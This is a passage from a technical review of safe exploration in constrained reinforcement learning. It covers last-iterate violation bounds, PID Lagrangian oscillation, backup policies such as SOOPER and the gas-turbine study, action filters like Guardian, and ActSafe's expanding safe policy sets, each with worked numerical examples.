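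The main theorem shows that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the strict violation stays below a constant however long training lasts, and the strict regret (the total reward lost compared with the best safe policy) grows at most like T^(5/6). In the best earlier method with a guarantee for its last policy, both totals could grow like T^(6/7), so FlexDOME improves the bound on violations much more than the bound on regret.

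Several assumptions limit what this means in practice. The environment must have a finite number of states and actions, and some policy must satisfy the constraint with room to spare. The agent doesn't need to know that policy, but the algorithm takes the size of the policy's safety gap as an input. Zuo and colleagues prove that the last policy's violation becomes exactly zero, but the detailed proof assumes the agent already knows how the environment works.

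The constant is also enormous. For a problem with 20 states, five actions, five steps per episode and a safety gap of 1, the formula gives an initial margin of about 41,000, although the constrained total can never exceed 5. The proof requires the margin to fall to half the safety gap, which takes more than 10³⁰ episodes. Until then, the proof allows the largest possible violation in every episode. A "near-constant" total violation eventually stops growing, but it can still be huge.

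In experiments on a problem of this size with 80,000 episodes, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by 0.00001. With that change, FlexDOME kept violations near zero in each episode, while two other algorithms oscillated and kept accumulating violations. When the safety threshold was fixed, FlexDOME gave up slightly more reward than the better of the two. It also oscillated when they removed the entropy bonus and the penalty on λ. The experiments support the design, but the theorem doesn't cover the smaller margin that made FlexDOME usable.

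Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, extend guarantees about the last policy to problems with too many states for a table, provided the values have a suitable mathematical structure. They also reduce the data needed. In small problems, a tenfold gain in accuracy multiplies the number of episodes needed by about a million under their bound, compared with 10¹⁴ under the earlier one. Their result applies to the last policy and doesn't limit the total violation during training.

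### Reacting too late

Like the multiplier, a controller that uses average costs reacts only after harm has occurred, and the delay can be long. In Simmer's Safety Gym tests, one epoch was 53,248 steps, or about 53 episodes. A controller that updated once per epoch would let a newly dangerous policy run for up to about 53 episodes before lowering the limit. The policy would then need more training to adapt to the new limit. Smoothing adds to the delay, since with q = 0.1 the smoothed error takes seven epochs to reflect half of a sudden change.

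Delay can also cause oscillation, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The ordinary multiplier is a running sum of the cost's excess over the limit, so it is largest just as the cost returns to the limit, and it pushes the cost well below it. The multiplier then shrinks, and the cost rises again. In their example, the multiplier lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost.

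The paper's remedy adds two terms to the sum, one for the current excess and one for its latest change. Suppose the limit is 25 and the average cost has risen from 15 to 22. The excess is −3, but the change is 7. With gains of 0.1 and 0.2, the two terms add −0.3 + 1.4 = 1.1 to the penalty before the agent has broken the limit. In a task where a four-legged robot had to press buttons, the added terms damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations.

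Other researchers have had less success with it. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between this method and an ordinary Lagrangian one, even after considerable tuning. *LOCU* (2026) applied it to several constraints at once and found that only a narrow range of gains kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when each state has its own multiplier, delay also makes the penalty first too weak and then too strong, and that using a neural network to set the multipliers makes this oscillation worse.

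Zhang and colleagues add an estimate of what is pushing the cost up or down, such as a recent policy change, and adjust the multiplier to cancel it. With the gradually changing target described above, their method reduced the frequency of violations by up to 74% and average cost by up to 67% across their tests, so a designer shouldn't expect reductions this large on every task.

*Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) waits until average reward and cost have levelled off, then moves the training limit in proportion to the gap between the desired cost and the measured one. If the desired cost is 25, the measured cost is 35 and the gain is 0.5, the limit falls by 5. The longer delay makes the measurements less sensitive to noise, but an agent whose cost levels off above the limit stays unsafe in the meantime.

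The remaining allowance z changes after every step, so it doesn't have this delay. An agent that has used most of its allowance can become more careful before the episode ends, if it has already learned which actions are safe.

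## Can an agent explore without any violations?

The Lagrange multiplier, the resized trust region and the scheduled limit all respond to costs the agent has already incurred. An agent with no other information can only react in this way, because it can't know an action is dangerous until it has tried it.

### Two environments that look the same

Suppose a machine has two buttons, and the agent presses one at each step. The left button always earns 1 point. In one environment the right button earns 10 points, and in another it destroys the machine. The agent can't tell which environment it is in until it presses the right button.

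Until the agent first presses the right button, it receives the same information in both environments, so any learning rule makes it behave the same way in both. If it eventually presses the button, it destroys the machine in the second environment, and if it never does, it loses 9 points per step forever in the first. Randomness only delays the problem. An agent with a 1% chance of pressing the right button at each step has a 63% chance of pressing it within 100 steps.

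*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) generalizes the argument to any agent that treats every computable environment as possible at the start.

VDBE does particularly badly here. Its ε starts at 1, so half the time it presses the right button on the very first step.

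A warning sign can help if it appears before the damage. If the machine heats up before it breaks, and the designer counts heat as a cost, the agent can learn to back off in time. But then the designer has told the agent in advance that heat matters.

### Asking for help

In Plaut and colleagues' method, the agent asks a mentor what to do, instead of experimenting, whenever its situation is unlike anything it has seen. The agent assumes that what it learns in one state also applies, less reliably, in similar states. They prove that, over time, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and it asks for help less often, even if some mistakes are permanent.

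The proof allows slow learning, however. The bound on total lost reward grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Halving the average loss can take 64 times as many steps with two dimensions, and about four million times as many with ten.

If there is no mentor, the agent might be able to do nothing instead. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that chooses between abstaining and following a baseline policy, and learns only when it can guarantee that a mistake won't be catastrophic. This works only if doing nothing is safe, which it isn't for a car on a motorway.

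### A backup policy

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to explore the controls of a gas turbine without damaging it. They point out that ε-greedy and softmax exploration aren't safe, because any random choice could be fatal.

Their simulated turbine earns more reward with more fuel, but high fuel levels also cause a humming that can destroy it. Each step multiplies the humming by twice the new fuel level, and the agent can change the fuel level by only 0.05 at a time. Any reward below −1 counts as fatal. Suppose the fuel level is 0.9, the humming is 3, and the agent cuts the fuel as fast as it can:

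| | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.90 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| After 1 step | 0.85 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| After 2 steps | 0.80 | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| After 3 steps | 0.75 | 12.2 | −3.6 |

The current reward is far above the best long-run average of 1.17, but no action can save the turbine now. A check that covers only the next step would detect this too late.

The method therefore uses a safety function and a backup policy that can return the turbine to a safe state. For each action, the safety function estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took that action and then switched to the backup policy. The agent tries the action only if this estimate is acceptable. It also explores in layers, trying all the apparently safe actions in familiar states before moving on to newly discovered states.

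In one experiment, the backup was a hand-written rule that moved the fuel level toward about 0.4. In another, the agent learned a backup from 324 example steps. The agent took no fatal steps in either experiment, and both produced enough data for a neural network to learn the best policy. But the agent explored a smaller area with the learned backup. Hans and colleagues explain that a weaker backup makes more actions look dangerous, though the agent also planned routes differently in the second experiment.

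These results come without a guarantee because the agent estimates the safety function from its data. Hans and colleagues leave measuring the error in that estimate to future work.

### A fixed test for permitted actions

Sometimes the designer already knows which actions are allowed. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes a test that correctly determines whether any action is allowed in any state. This test works from the first step, unlike a learned cost critic that makes the agent resample risky actions.

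The learner can propose any action, and a filter replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. If a car proposes an acceleration of 0.8 and the maximum is 0.3, it accelerates at 0.3. When the learner updates its values, it considers only permitted actions in the next state. Cai and colleagues prove that repeating these updates converges to the correct values for an agent restricted to permitted actions.

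The proof requires at least one permitted action in every state. It covers learning but not safety, which depends entirely on the test that approves actions. A test that checked only the turbine's next reward would have approved the actions that led to its destruction.

The experiments used Atari games, with these average scores:

| Game | No filter | Lagrangian method | Learned classifier | Guardian |
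|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seaquest* | 1,894 | 2,450 | 2,760 | 3,062 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 3,124 | 3,946 | 3,851 | 4,686 |
| *Q\*bert* | 10,217 | 12,864 | 13,217 | 14,627 |
| *Bank Heist* | 473 | 846 | 937 | 1,346 |
| *Hero* | 6,146 | 6,421 | 6,372 | 6,872 |

The filter raised the score in every game, probably because a player who loses fewer lives has more time to score. Atari is therefore a favourable test, since playing safely usually also earns more reward.

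In a separate evaluation on *Seaquest*, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps with Guardian and 4,156 with the learned classifier. A complete safety test that the program always applied would have prevented violations altogether, so either the test missed some dangers or this evaluation ran the learner without its filter.

### A safe starting policy

Even when nobody can list the safe actions, a controller known to be safe is often available. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that starts with such a controller and repeats its policy until it has enough data to be confident about others. The agent then considers only policies whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit, and chooses the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate.

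If the agent knows a safe policy, then with high probability no policy it runs exceeds the limit on expected cost, though individual episodes still can. If it doesn't know one, the second algorithm guarantees only that the total violation stays bounded, and safe episodes can cancel out unsafe ones in that total.

Under this guarantee, the agent may have to stay on its starting policy for a long time. In a problem with 20 states, five actions, five steps per episode and a starting policy whose cost is 1 below the limit, a run of a billion episodes with 90% confidence requires the agent to use that policy for at least 35 million episodes.

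Two results from late 2026 offer similar guarantees. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows a bounded amount of violation during an initial estimation phase, after which every policy the agent runs is safe with high probability. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps the agent a margin away from the safety limit throughout. For example, if the agent is confident that its margin is at least 4, one update can use up at most 2 of it. The chance of failure adds up over the run, so a 0.01% risk per update allows a risk of up to 10% over 1,000 updates.

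### Handing control back in time

A more practical method is SOOPER, which Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. It starts with a cautious policy, the prior, from a simulator or from existing data. Before each action, the agent adds two numbers:

1. the cost so far in this episode
2. a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if it takes this action and the prior controls everything afterwards

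If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior takes over. With a limit of 25 and a cost so far of 8, for example, the agent can take an action with an estimated future cost of 14, but not one with an estimate of 19. (This ignores discounting.)

The agent practises in a learned model of the environment. Each practice run ends when the prior would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would then earn. The agent therefore learns to keep control when it can safely do better than the prior.

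Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the limit in every episode. The total reward it loses compared with the best safe policy also grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The main assumption is demanding because the prior's expected cost must be no higher than the best policy's from every state, including states the prior would never have reached by itself.

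In five simulated tasks where the dynamics differed from those used to train the prior, SOOPER's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. It earned at least as much reward as every other method that stayed within the limit. Each average covered 128 runs, so individual runs could have exceeded the limit.

The agent also learned on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, its average cost stayed within the limit, and it ended with about twice the prior's reward.

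A good prior also speeds up learning. In a navigation task, a backup that only braked kept the robot safe, but the robot learned more slowly than with a prior that could already reach a larger goal.

### Expanding the set of safe policies

A starting policy keeps the agent safe, but the best policy may be very different from it. In *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), the agent explores specifically to find out which other policies are safe.

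The agent learns a model that predicts the next state and how uncertain that prediction is. Many different environments are consistent with the data, and ActSafe judges the cost of each policy by the worst of them. Among the policies that pass, it runs the one expected to visit the most uncertain states. Suppose the limit is 10 and there are three policies:

| Policy | Uncertainty along the route | Lowest plausible cost | Highest plausible cost |
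|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 14 |

ActSafe chooses B. The agent would learn more from policy C, which might be the safest of the three, but C's cost could also be 14. Running B makes the model more accurate, which may bring C's highest plausible cost below 10. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent stops exploring for information and maximises reward within the set it has found.

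Under the paper's assumptions, every episode is safe with high probability, and the agent eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach by expanding its set of safe policies. The agent needs a safe policy to start with, the environment must respond smoothly to its actions, and the designer must know how smooth that response is.

The theoretical version expands its set of policies extremely slowly because it adds only policies that are close enough to one already in the set. In a task with 1,000 steps, a cost of up to 1 per step and a limit of 25, a new policy could shift the next state by an average of only 0.0025% of the noise level. The bound on the number of episodes also grows with at least the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

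The practical version of ActSafe drops the closeness rule and accepts any policy whose highest plausible cost is within the limit. It incurred no cost over ten episodes of exploration in two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. A version that ignored uncertainty was unsafe. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward on the pendulum.

For robots that learn from camera images, ActSafe uses an ensemble of neural networks and adds a penalty to the estimated cost when the networks disagree. The designer chooses the size of the penalty, so the proof no longer applies. The agent also had 200,000 warm-up steps in which safety didn't count, because a network with random weights can't predict danger. After that, it violated the limit much less than the other methods, though it usually earned slightly less reward than the best of them.

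Staying safe sometimes made exploration faster. In a harder version of the cart task, ActSafe learned enough from 1 million exploratory steps, while an unrestricted method needed 1.25 million. The unrestricted agent spent part of its time in unsafe regions irrelevant to the task.

### When the model is too confident

The guarantees for ActSafe and SOOPER require the true environment to be among those the agent considers plausible. If it isn't, the agent can mistake unsafe settings for safe ones. As a simpler example, suppose a robot's current setting is 5 points above the safety threshold, and the designer believes that safety changes by at most 2 points per unit of adjustment. Every setting within 2.5 units then looks safe, but if the true maximum is 4 points, settings more than 1.25 units away may be unsafe.

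Many methods use a more abstract measure of smoothness, the norm of the unknown function in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Roughly, a larger norm allows the function to vary more sharply. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that too high a bound on this norm makes the agent overly cautious, while too low a bound can make it unsafe.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues examined SafeOpt, an influential method that tunes a system while avoiding unsafe settings, in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). To their knowledge, every implementation had replaced the uncertainty bounds from the proofs with rules of thumb, which lost the safety guarantee. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) adds that engineers currently can't derive a valid norm bound from what they typically know. It concludes that methods relying on such a bound can't guarantee safety in practice,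 and cites experiments in which an invalid bound led to significant violations.

Fiedler and colleagues propose a version that needs only a limit on how fast safety can change, as in the robot example. Engineers can judge such a limit more easily, but they can still get it wrong. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data, deliberately on the high side, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. The designer no longer has to know the norm, but must make assumptions about how well it can be estimated from the data.

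### When conditions change

A starting policy, or prior, is known to be safe only in the conditions where it has been checked. Wendl and colleagues trained priors without disturbances and then added random noise of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. SOOPER stayed within the limit in all five tasks, but these priors were deliberately cautious. Handing control to a prior can't make the agent safe if the prior itself has become unsafe.

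A similar test of ActSafe changed a simulated robot's motors and floor friction after 300,000 steps. ActSafe adapted safely when it used pessimistic cost estimates and an optimiser that stays away from the limit, but it sometimes exceeded the limit without them. Pessimism also reduced reward in some cases, so a designer who expects larger changes has to accept slower progress.

### When the safe set is too small

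An agent can also be perfectly safe and never reach its goal. Suppose a robot can cross a ravine safely at a walk or a run, but falls at any speed in between. If it starts at a walk and speeds up gradually, it will never discover that running is safe.

*Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) excludes such cases from its guarantee, because an agent that runs only safe policies can't cross the gap. Its method learns without resets, so the agent must always have a plan that leads back to a known safe region, whichever plausible model is correct. The method finds nearly all the safe policies connected to its starting set, and no others.

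More data doesn't help with a disconnected set. The designer has to supply a second starting policy, a model that already covers running, or a simulator in which the robot can fall. Excessive pessimism can also block exploration, even without a real gap, as it did for the cautious maze agents that took neither route to the goal.

### Adaptive exploration inside the safe set

A rule such as VDBE can still set how often the agent explores, provided that a separate mechanism determines which actions are allowed. Guardian's filter is the simplest case. If the allowed actions never change and the agent keeps trying all of them, Watkins and Dayan's convergence result applies to the smaller problem containing only those actions, so the agent can learn correct values without ever stepping off the cliff.

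The agent should draw its random actions directly from the permitted list. Suppose only actions 1 and 2 are permitted out of four, numbered 1 to 4. If a filter instead replaces each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one, action 2 receives 75% of the random choices and action 1 only 25%. The update weight δ should also be one divided by the number of permitted actions, which makes it 0.5 here instead of 0.25.

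SOOPER's check works with any way of choosing actions. When Wendl and colleagues combined it with a different learning algorithm, the safety guarantee still held. However, the agent learned more slowly and was no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. An ε-greedy agent could check each random action the same way. The cost estimate wouldn't need to account for later exploration, because the prior could take over at the next step. This would avoid what happened with the 20 cliff tiles, where small risks added up to a fall on most crossings.

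ActSafe requires more care because it approves whole policies. A policy that is safe when the agent follows it exactly may be unsafe at ε = 0.2. The agent must include ε when it calculates the highest plausible cost, and repeat the calculation before raising ε in response to a surprise.

Random exploration is also a poor way to enlarge the safe set. Expanding the set requires data about uncertain states near its edge, but VDBE responds to changes in reward estimates. In ActSafe's harder cart task, an agent that explored uniformly at random failed to learn a useful policy, even though it was allowed to be unsafe at first.
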